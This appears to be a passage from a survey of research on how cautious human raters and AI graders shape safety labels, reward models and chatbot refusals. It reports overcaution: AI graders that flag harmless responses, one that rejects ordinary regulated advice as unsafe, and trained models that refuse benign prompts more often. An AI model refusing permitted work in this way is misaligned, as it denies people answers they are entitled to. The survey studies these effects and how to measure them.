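Training moves the model's probability towards w instead of 100%, and each rater's reliability becomes the average w of their labels. Suppose a rater prefers a refusal that the model gives a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's reliability is 90%, w is 69%. If it is 60%, w is 27%, so the label has much less effect.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, which has comparisons from 227 raters. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. After adjusting for response length, Llama-3-8B's win rate was 41.1% with reliability weighting and 36.7% with ordinary direct preference optimisation. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 31.8% and 28.8%. In a separate experiment, the researchers added random error to the labels, and the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the amount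 added.

Unlike random error, caution pushes labels in one direction. The method estimates raters' reliability partly from the model's current preferences, so if the model starts out too cautious, tolerant raters would tend to get low reliability estimates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method fail, although they didn't see this in their experiments.

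In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead apply the Dawid–Skene model before training to estimate whether the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. They drop pairs estimated to be ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters judge a pair, a unanimous choice counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split.

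On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate was 42.5% without the Dawid–Skene step and 45.4% without the weighting, so most of the gain came from the estimated labels. But Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Raters with few labels also got unstable and sometimes very low reliability scores.

The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. In safety data, many of the dropped pairs might be borderline requests that divide cautious and relaxed raters, so the model would learn mostly from clear cases. Huang and colleagues used only judgements of helpfulness, so their results don't show how dropping these pairs would affect refusals.

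Neither method's reliability score can identify a cautious rater. Huang and colleagues average a rater's accuracy over the possible true labels. With only safe and unsafe labels, Ana would correctly label 90% of unsafe items and 70% of safe ones, while Ben would correctly label 70% of unsafe items and 90% of safe ones. Both would get a reliability of 80%. The full Dawid–Skene model distinguishes them, but averaging removes the difference.

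*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows a rater's weight to be negative. Its reward model multiplies the gap between two scores by the rater's trust value, so it ignores raters whose value is near zero and reverses the choices of those whose value is negative. Flipping the sign of every trust value and every reward fits the data equally well, so the method needs a majority of reliable raters to find the right signs. The researchers tested it on simulated control tasks, not language models. A single trust value also couldn't represent caution, because a cautious rater agrees with other raters when two responses differ only in helpfulness but disagrees when the more helpful one is also riskier.

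None of these three studies measured refusals, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model. Two other experiments involved safety labels, but changed or selected labels without weighting raters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled comparisons of harmlessness, and the researchers kept the 30% of labels it was most confident in. A larger model trained on these scored 72.3% on the paper's measure of alignment, compared with 66.2% for one trained on human labels.

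Ferrao and colleagues replaced the original labels of their prompts with the students' labels, 28% of which were different. A safety classifier trained on the new labels had an F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for the old labels. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The new labels moved 15% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe, so the overall threshold hardly changed. Correcting for caution would mostly change labels in one direction, which could affect a model quite differently.

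## Models that predict each rater's judgement

Reweighting and correction both produce one label per item. Another approach is to keep every rater's labels and train a model to predict how each person would judge a new item. After training, a developer can choose whose judgement to follow, and can change that choice without collecting new labels. These predictions have become noticeably better in 2026, but even if a model can predict every rater's threshold, the developer must still decide which threshold to use.

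### A separate output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one language model to predict all the raters in a dataset at once. A shared part, the encoder, turns a text into 768 numbers. Each rater has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. With safe/unsafe labels, the layer for rater i amounts to

log-odds(rater i flags text x) = b_i + w_i · h(x),

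where h(x) is the encoder's list of numbers and w_i contains a weight for each of them. This is close to the yes/no Rasch model. The constant b_i raises or lowers the chance of a flag on every text, so it can carry the rater's general caution. The weights let a rater be strict about some content and relaxed about the rest. They do a similar job to the weights in an Annotator Policy Model, but the numbers they apply to have no names, so nobody can read a rater's rules from them.

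The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech. Each post had about three labels, and each rater had labelled about 4,800 posts on average. For each post, the researchers took the majority vote of the 18 raters' predicted labels and compared it with the real majority label.

| Training method | F1 (out of 100) | Posts flagged per 100 that the majority called hateful |
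|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 57.3 | 139 |
| 18 separate models, one per rater | 53.5 | 72 |
| Shared encoder, one output per rater | 59.5 | 102 |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The model trained on majority labels flagged about 39% more posts than the majority did, and most of its false alarms contained terms such as slurs or the names of social groups. The shared model flagged almost exactly as many posts as the majority. Both models used the same raters and labels, so the training method alone caused this large shift in threshold. The shared model took about 9% longer to train than the model trained on majority labels, and 18 separate models took almost eight times as long.

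A separate output for each rater needs a lot of labels. On a second dataset, in which 82 raters labelled emotions in Reddit posts, the shared model beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. Some raters had fewer than 100 labels, and a few had no positive examples for some emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model did better on four of the six, though the differences were small.

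### Learned descriptions of raters

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, store a rater as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. The model adds this list to its representation of the text, so the rest of the network is the same for everyone. The researchers also tried a second embedding, based on the labels that the rater gave to other items. Each possible label has its own embedding, and the rater's is their average. With two labels, this comes to

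share flagged × E(unsafe) + share passed × E(safe).

In this formula, only the share of items flagged differs between raters. The second embedding is therefore another form of the simplest measure of caution, and it has the same flaw if raters saw different items.

The flagging-rate embedding worked better than the freely learned embedding on a dataset of hate speech labels from 819 people, who had each labelled about 60 tweets. A BERT model that saw only the text predicted 75.1% of individual labels. Adding the learned embedding raised this to 75.7%, and adding the flagging-rate embedding raised it to 76.7%. With so few labels per person, a model may not be able to learn much more than each rater's general strictness. The flagging-rate embeddings always lie on a line, because each is a weighted average of the same two points. Deng and colleagues suggest that the spectrum they saw when they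 plotted these embeddings may reflect political attitudes, but it would have appeared whatever the raters believed.

Embeddings helped far more with judgements of sentiment on a five-point scale, where using both kinds of embedding raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6%. Simply adding the rater's code to the text made predictions worse on most datasets.

A compromise is to model clusters of raters who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that cluster models outperformed both majority labels and a model of each individual. Cluster models also need fewer outputs than individual models, and each output is trained on several people's labels. But a cluster can't represent someone who is cautious in an unusual way.

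### Juries

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicts individual raters' judgements so that a developer can choose which raters to represent. Its model combines a language model with techniques from recommender systems, such as those that predict how much a person will like a film. The developer specifies the jury's make-up, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four racial groups. The software repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's score and takes the jury's average. The final verdict is the median of these averages.

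Drawing more than one jury matters for borderline items because a single jury's verdict depends partly on who is drawn. If 40% of eligible raters would flag a comment, a majority of a 12-person jury would still flag it about 16% of the time.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging whether comments are toxic. Compared with the raters in the original dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted a single score per comment for all jurors.

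Part of that improvement may come from a simple adjustment for each rater. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding one fixed offset per rater to a toxicity model made its predictions for individuals far more accurate. A fair test of any rater model should therefore include this baseline, which needs few labels and is easy to explain.

### Predicting harm ratings in PluriHarms

A large language model can also predict a rater's scores without extra training. For *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues gave models one person's scores for 100 of the 150 prompts and asked them to predict that person's scores for the other 50. For comparison, they gave the models the average scores for the same 100 prompts instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's mean error was 0.195 with the person's own scores and 0.256 with the average scores.

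These figures are comparable only if the researchers measured both sets of predictions against the same target, either individuals' scores or averages. They appear to have used individuals' scores for both, since Li and colleagues describe calculating the error for each rater and then averaging over raters. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, listing the lowest possible error as 0 for personalised predictions but 0.206 for predictions about the group. If the target were the average, a perfect group prediction would have an error of 0.

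The limit of 0.206 also means that someone who knew how the group had scored each test prompt, but nothing about the rater, would have done almost as well as GPT-5 did with 100 of the rater's own scores.

Li and colleagues didn't test a per-rater offset, but its effect can be roughly estimated. Figures from Ghafouri and colleagues imply that raters' average scores in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If errors follow a bell curve, GPT-5's mean error of 0.256 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 points. Removing the differences between raters' averages would reduce that to about 29.5 points, or a mean error of 0.235. An offset would therefore provide about a third of the gain from personal examples. That share would be about a fifth if the standard deviation of raters' averages were 10 points, and a little over half if it were 16. An offset would also correct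 any tendency of GPT-5 to score everything too high or too low, which could make its share larger.

Newer models predict individuals better.

| Model | Error when fitted to the individual | Error when fitted to the group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5 | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.176 | 0.228 |
| Kimi-K3, with thinking | 0.168 | 0.235 |
| SubJudge | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.206 |

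By the same arithmetic, someone who knew the group's score for each prompt and each rater's offset would have an error of about 0.18. The best models in the table do slightly better. If the estimate is right, they capture something beyond a rater's general caution, such as concern about particular topics or a habit of using the ends of the scale.

SubJudge is a small model that Shi and colleagues trained to predict individual raters' judgements. It takes a prompt and ten demographic facts about a person, and was trained on AI judges' comparisons of such prompt-person pairs. A version trained directly on people's ratings did about equally well, with an error of 0.164. However, the same 100 people were in the training and test data, and the ten facts together nearly identify each of them, so a model trained on their ratings could learn individual habits. The result therefore doesn't show that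 demographics predict how cautious a new person will be.

GPT-4.1's error was 0.196 when it predicted directly from a person's scores, but 0.233 when it first summarised those scores as a list of values and predicted from the summary. The instructions asked for general values and beliefs, so a summary could describe what the rater cares about without recording how high their scores usually are. Adding the person's average score to the summary would be an easy way to check whether this explains the higher error.

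### Rewards that depend on the rater

To influence a chatbot's training, a rater's predicted judgement has to enter the reward model. An ordinary reward model gives response y to request x a score r(x, y). A rater-conditioned model gives it a score for a particular rater i, for example

r(x, y, i) = helpfulness(x, y) − w_i × harm(x, y) + b_i.

This is the earlier formula for comparisons, with a separate weight and offset for each rater. The offset b_i still cancels in comparisons and doesn't affect which response scores highest, so only w_i, the weight on harm, can represent caution. If one response is more helpful by 2 and more harmful by 1.5, the gap between the scores is 2 − 1.5w_i, so the rater prefers the safer response when w_i exceeds 1.33.

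An offset is still useful for predicting safe/unsafe labels. A developer with both kinds of data could learn offsets from the labels and weights from the comparisons. Most reward models don't calculate helpfulness and harm separately, so in practice an embedding for each rater would have to encode that rater's weight.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, condition the reward on a group g instead of an individual:

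P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r(A, g) − r(B, g)) / u_g)).

The temperature u_g represents how decisively the group chooses. A higher value moves the probability towards 50% but can't reverse a preference, so temperature alone can't turn a tolerant group into a cautious one. An embedding for the group can reverse a preference if the network combines it with the content of the response. If the network only added the embedding to the score, the embedding would cancel out, as b_i does.

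On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this model predicted 64% of choices, compared with 61% for a model that ignored groups. But the groups were values such as "Justice & Rights" that the researchers attached to each comparison, so a rater's group could change between comparisons. We can therefore learn little from this result about raters who are consistently cautious.

Parappan and Henao also tested their method on the safety labels in DICES-990, grouping raters by gender, ethnicity, age, education and country. Training included a penalty when the predicted share of each label in a group differed from the real share, which should keep the model from overstating a group's caution. The method scored an AUC of 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.66 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.70 for one with a separate output per rater.

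Parappan and Henao averaged all the raters' outputs before scoring the model with separate outputs, so it gave the same prediction for everyone, while their own method used each rater's demographic groups. They could have scored each rater's own output instead, because the test held out conversations, not raters. The comparison therefore shows that demographic information improves on a single shared prediction, but not that groups predict caution better than a person's own labels do.

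Reward models are still weak at predicting personal preferences in general. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several, and their scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses. Tests of such models may also fail to measure differences in how much caution users want. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the people who checked responses rated harmlessness as part of general quality, separately from how well a response met the user's personal criteria. A model that is equally cautious with everyone could therefore do well on the benchmark.

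These results concern predictions of labels and choices. Parappan and Henao didn't train a chatbot with their reward model, so we don't know how conditioning on raters or groups would change the chatbot's refusals.

### New raters and stored identities

A model that has learned about particular raters has no information about a new one, which engineers call the cold-start problem. When Deng and colleagues tested their embeddings on raters who weren't in the training data, accuracy on the hate speech labels was 73.6% to 74.2%, slightly below the 74.9% of a model that used no rater information. On sentiment, accuracy fell from 43.9% to between 37.0% and 40.8%.

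General caution needs few labels, though. A sensible method starts a new rater at the panel's average and moves away from it as labels arrive. With the spread estimated for *PluriHarms*, the best offset after n ratings is roughly

n / (n + 3) × the average gap between the rater's scores and the usual scores for those prompts.

If a new rater scores ten prompts an average of 20 points higher than other people do, the estimated offset is about 15 points. After three such ratings, it would be 10. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's feedback may overfit to it and amplify extreme preferences. Starting from the average also limits this risk.

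Learning what a rater thinks about particular topics takes more data, and the choice of examples matters when there are few. When Li and colleagues gave models only 10 or 20 of a person's scores, the models predicted better if those scores were for prompts similar to the one in question than if they were chosen at random. With 50 scores, similar examples had no advantage.

Some of the information these methods store about raters is sensitive. An embedding can reveal something a rater never disclosed. Deng and colleagues argue that their method protects privacy because it uses anonymous codes and no demographic data, but when they grouped the raters in the sentiment data by their embeddings, the groups differed in their most common demographic features. A rater's past scores reveal even more, since they may include judgements about self-harm or sexual content, and a written value profile directly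 describes the rater's beliefs.

An offset reveals much less, because it is a single number. A developer who only needs to correct for general caution therefore has both privacy and statistical reasons to use the simplest model. The privacy problem is worse if the developer models users as well as paid raters, because users haven't agreed to have their moral views measured as part of a job.

### Which threshold to act on

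One prompt in *PluriHarms* asks about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities. Shi and colleagues point out that the prompt's harm ratings cover the whole range from 0 to 100, with an average of 51. Even if a model predicted all 100 ratings perfectly, the developer would still have to choose a rule for deciding from them whether a chatbot should answer, and that rule affects who gets the same treatment.

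| Rule | Two users with the same request | When the developer recruits new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater | Same answer | Threshold may shift |
| Chosen jury | Same answer | Threshold may shift if the jury draws on the new raters |
| Stated policy level | Same answer | Threshold stays put |
| User's own setting | Possibly different answers | Existing users' settings stay put |

Averaging the predicted judgements gives more consistent results than collecting a few labels per item. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that different people usually label different items, so two texts containing the same offensive phrase can get opposite majority labels. This inconsistency disappears if the model predicts every rater's judgement of every item. But the cut-off still has to be chosen separately. The chatbot would refuse the question about job applicants with a cut-off of 50 and answer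 it with a cut-off of 55.

A jury makes explicit whose judgements are used. Developers can also use different juries for different subjects, and Gordon and colleagues suggest including religious groups when a comment is about religion. The threshold may then change abruptly between subjects, so two similar requests could get different answers because the software assigned them to different juries. A developer could also pick jurors for their tolerance and present the result as the public's judgement. Publishing the jury's average caution along with its demographics would make this harder to hide.

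With a stated policy level, the developer decides how much harm to tolerate and uses raters to measure harm. In the reward formula, the developer chooses one value of w for everyone. In a model with separate outputs, the developer could add a policy expert as one more rater and follow only the expert's predicted judgement, though the other raters' labels would still help train the shared encoder. This rule is the most consistent, and it is the natural choice when raters are supposed to apply a policy. But the policy may be wrong about something the other raters notice, so their predicted judgements are worth keeping as a warning.

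The developer can also choose not to decide some cases automatically. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) predicts individual raters' labels, combines them into an estimate of how the crowd would divide, and lets a classifier answer only if its own probabilities are close to that estimate. For hate speech, the method was competitive with existing ways of deciding when to abstain. Abstaining has a less obvious meaning for a chatbot, because saying nothing is a refusal. Asking the user what the information is for would be a better equivalent, at least where an honest answer would change the decision.

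### Limits that don't vary by person

Letting each user set the threshold is the most direct way to respect different views. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues see an opportunity for international platforms to adapt one model to local values without retraining it. The case for user-set thresholds is strong for content that mainly affects the person who reads it, such as crude jokes, because someone who doesn't mind them loses something when the chatbot applies a stranger's standard.

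The argument is much weaker when other people bear the harm. A burglar who asks how to open a lock would choose the most tolerant setting, and the homeowner would have no say. A user's risk tolerance also differs from their need for an answer. A nurse who asks which objects people use to harm themselves needs the answer for her work, even if she is very cautious. With a setting based on each user's past judgements, the model would refuse her and answer a reckless user.

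*One Adapts to Any* suggests keeping personal rewards within global safety constraints, or adding a shared safety model that filters the results. In terms of the reward formula, the chatbot would never give a response whose harm exceeded some limit L, and the user's own w would matter only below L. This answers the objection about burglars if L is low enough, but it brings back the original problem, since L is also a threshold that somebody has to judge. If cautious raters' labels determine L, the lock question could end up above it, and the chatbot would refuse to answer whatever the user's setting. A developer could check for this by testing benign requests with the user setting at its most tolerant. Any remaining refusals would come from the shared limit or another fixed part of the system.

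## AI graders and their own caution

Many developers now use AI graders, language models that label or score responses in place of human raters. Using a single grader removes the differences between raters, but its own threshold for flagging a response affects every label. Graders differ from people and from one another in how readily they flag responses, and a grader's threshold can change between versions.

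### How AI graders compare with people

In an early study, *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared five language models' safety ratings of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 with ratings from 112 people. GPT-4's safe/unsafe labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe. The median human rater's correlation was 0.51, so GPT-4 followed the consensus better than most individuals did. The average rating of three randomly chosen people had a higher correlation, 0.72.

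GPT-4 didn't seem especially cautious or tolerant overall. It passed 27 conversations that most people flagged, and flagged 21 that most people passed. In 17 of the 27, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot had made a biased statement or failed to denounce a hateful one. GPT-4 was more tolerant than people about advice and more cautious about prejudice, which a single estimate of its caution would not have shown.

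Sachdeva and Boudol measured the thresholds of nine newer models. They fixed a scale of hatefulness using human ratings, then placed the AI graders on it with the many-facet Rasch model. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. Higher "severity" in this study means less caution.

All nine models had lower severity than the median human, so they were more cautious. Their severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-5.4 were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers about a comment, Llama would choose the one that rates the comment as more hateful about 75% of the time.

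The nine values have a standard deviation of about 0.33 on the log-odds scale. The equivalent figure for the human raters in DICES is roughly 1.4, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Replacing a varied crowd with one of these models would therefore probably reduce differences in caution but make the average label more cautious.

More capable models tended to be less cautious. Across 33 models, the correlation between severity and a general capability index was 0.52, so capability accounts for about 27% of the variation in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that training methods may have changed over time, or that better models make finer distinctions. The correlation is too weak to predict any particular grader's threshold.

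Agreement between AI graders is also poor evidence that they share people's standards. The nine models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. They agreed especially well on whether a comment was hate speech overall, but that was also the question where they agreed least with the median human answer. The researchers think the models tend to label any negative language near a mention of a targeted group as hate speech.

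Results for chatbot responses are mixed. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI graders agreed with people on 80 examples at least as well as the people agreed with one another. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was significantly stricter than human raters on 152 responses.

### Disagreement about advice and crises

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares how six AI graders judged the same responses. The graders agreed fairly well about responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, with agreement of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was −0.04 for responses about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice.

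The disagreement about advice came largely from Claude Haiku 4.5. It rated most of these responses unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other graders rated most of them safe. Whether a chatbot should give such advice is a policy question, but if a developer's instructions left it out, the answer would depend on the grader.

AI graders also differ in how they judge responses to people in distress. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude flagged 30.8% of the chatbot's turns in crisis conversations as failures, while Gemini flagged 9.7%. A developer would get about three times as many failure labels from Claude as from Gemini, though these rates can't establish which grader was right.

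### False flags and over-refusal

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) stud
ies what happens when a developer sends difficult cases to a second AI grader. The main grader, a commercial product called Jev, gives the probability that a response is harmful. If Jev's confidence in its verdict is below 93%, the response can go to another grader.

Two people labelled a sample of responses, including 40 from this uncertain band. They labelled nine of the 40 harmful and 31 harmless. GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones (58.1%). The newer GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of those 31 (25.8%).

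By the signal detection formulas, GPT-4o mini had a c of about −0.5, meaning it was cautious, and a d′ of about 0.6, meaning it was only a little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless responses in these hard cases. Both figures are rough because there were so few responses. The two people also often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21 over the whole sample, but at most three of the 31 "harmless" responses had a harmful label from either person. Even if GPT-4o mini was right to flag all three, it wrongly flagged 15 of the other 28.

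Lee and colleagues also trained models with these graders, so their study can measure effects on over-refusal. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused benign prompts that sound alarming, taken from OR-Bench, after two training runs with each grading method. The methods differ in how they graded responses to harmful prompts. In every run, Jev penalised refusals of other prompts.

| Grader for responses to harmful prompts | Refusals, first run | Refusals, second run |
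|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 25.6% | 15.7% |
| Jev, with uncertain cases sent to GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Before training, Llama refused 28.7% of these prompts. Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini raised refusals well above that level in both runs, as one would expect if its false flags taught the model to refuse. But the grader's caution can't be the whole explanation, because using GPT-4o mini for every response to a harmful prompt had a much smaller effect. The reward also changed form, since Jev gave a probability and GPT-4o mini gave only a yes or no. With Qwen2.5-7B, refusals varied so much between runs that the grader's effect is unclear.

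### The same error in every label

The case for a single grader is that it treats similar requests alike, while a human panel may not if different people judge them. An AI grader usually gives the same text a similar score each time, but rewording the text can change the score. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded advice without changing its content, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time.

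The disadvantage is that an AI grader's errors don't average out the way the independent errors of a large human panel do. If a grader's flag rate is 10 percentage points too high, it will be off by 10 points however many items it labels.

Using a single grader also hides disagreement. When people split seven to three in favour of refusing the lock question, the reward model learns to score the refusal only modestly higher. If a grader prefers the refusal every time, the best-fitting score gap has no upper limit, and the reward model treats a borderline request as a clear one. Asking the grader for a probability preserves some uncertainty, but that uncertainty may not match the division among people. Movva and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could not predict which conversations in DICES would divide White raters from Black, Asian or Latino raters. Newer models are better at predicting individual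 judgements, so a developer could ask for a range of views, but it would have to check those predictions against real people.

Adding more AI graders helps less than adding more people, because the graders often make the same mistakes. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated ρ at 0.39 for nine graders on a task that involved identifying contradictions. The panel was therefore worth only 2.2 independent graders, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the value of a ten-grader panel at 3.5, and found that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

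Safety graders also share errors, including some that make labels too permissive. In one test by Lee and colleagues, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses. Two open safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. A second AI grader is therefore a poor substitute for a human check.

### New versions of a grader

The best evidence on how updates change a grader comes from essay scoring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A grader's correlation with human scores therefore provides almost no information about its threshold. On English essays, the models' average scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as those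 of trained human raters.

The study included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. If a safety grader changed like this, a developer could think its chatbot had become more dangerous when only the grader had changed. Averaging repeated scores from the same version wouldn't help. Sunkavalli found averaging made scores more stable but not as accurate as a trained human's.

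Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used research proposals to test the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Correcting for the average difference between versions isn't always enough. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would work for both. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which no correction could fix.

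Some updates make little difference. Lee and colleagues found that two versions of Jev gave the same verdict on at least 98% of items in each of their test sets. The essay and proposal results show that a developer should test for a change in threshold, but they don't show how large a change to expect, because none of them involved safety labels.

### Checking and adjusting a grader

The basic check, as with human raters, is a set of anchor items with trusted human labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes mixing these items into the grader's ordinary work at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so a shift in the grader's scores on them must come from the grader, not the chatbot it is grading.

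The anchors should resemble the items the AI grader will rate in practice. In Zhang and Yang's study, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. As with human raters, most anchors should be borderline, and the developer should estimate c and d′ separately for each topic, so that a grader's tolerance on advice can't cancel out its caution on prejudice.

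If the grader is too cautious, the developer can change its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict rubric with a lenient one and found that between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, almost all from unsafe to safe. This makes an AI grader's threshold much easier to move than a person's, but the same wording can affect two graders very differently. The developer should therefore test the new instructions on anchors that it didn't use to write them. It should also check that the grader still catches harmful responses, since a grader that passed everything would have no false flags.

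After an update, the developer should have both versions label the same anchors. The developer can then check whether the labels that changed moved mostly in one direction, as when checking a human rater for drift, and use the human labels to see whether any extra flags are correct. In Sunkavalli's data, comparing scores for 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change reliably took about 100 essays. A safety team with only safe/unsafe labels would probably need more items.

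Rerunning the grader costs little. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to rescore 4,324 items with the new version of Jev. The main expense is human labels. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can drift away from human judgement when users start asking different things. People therefore need to label a random sample of recent responses from time to time, including some that the grader confidently passed. The developer can add these labelled responses to the anchors.
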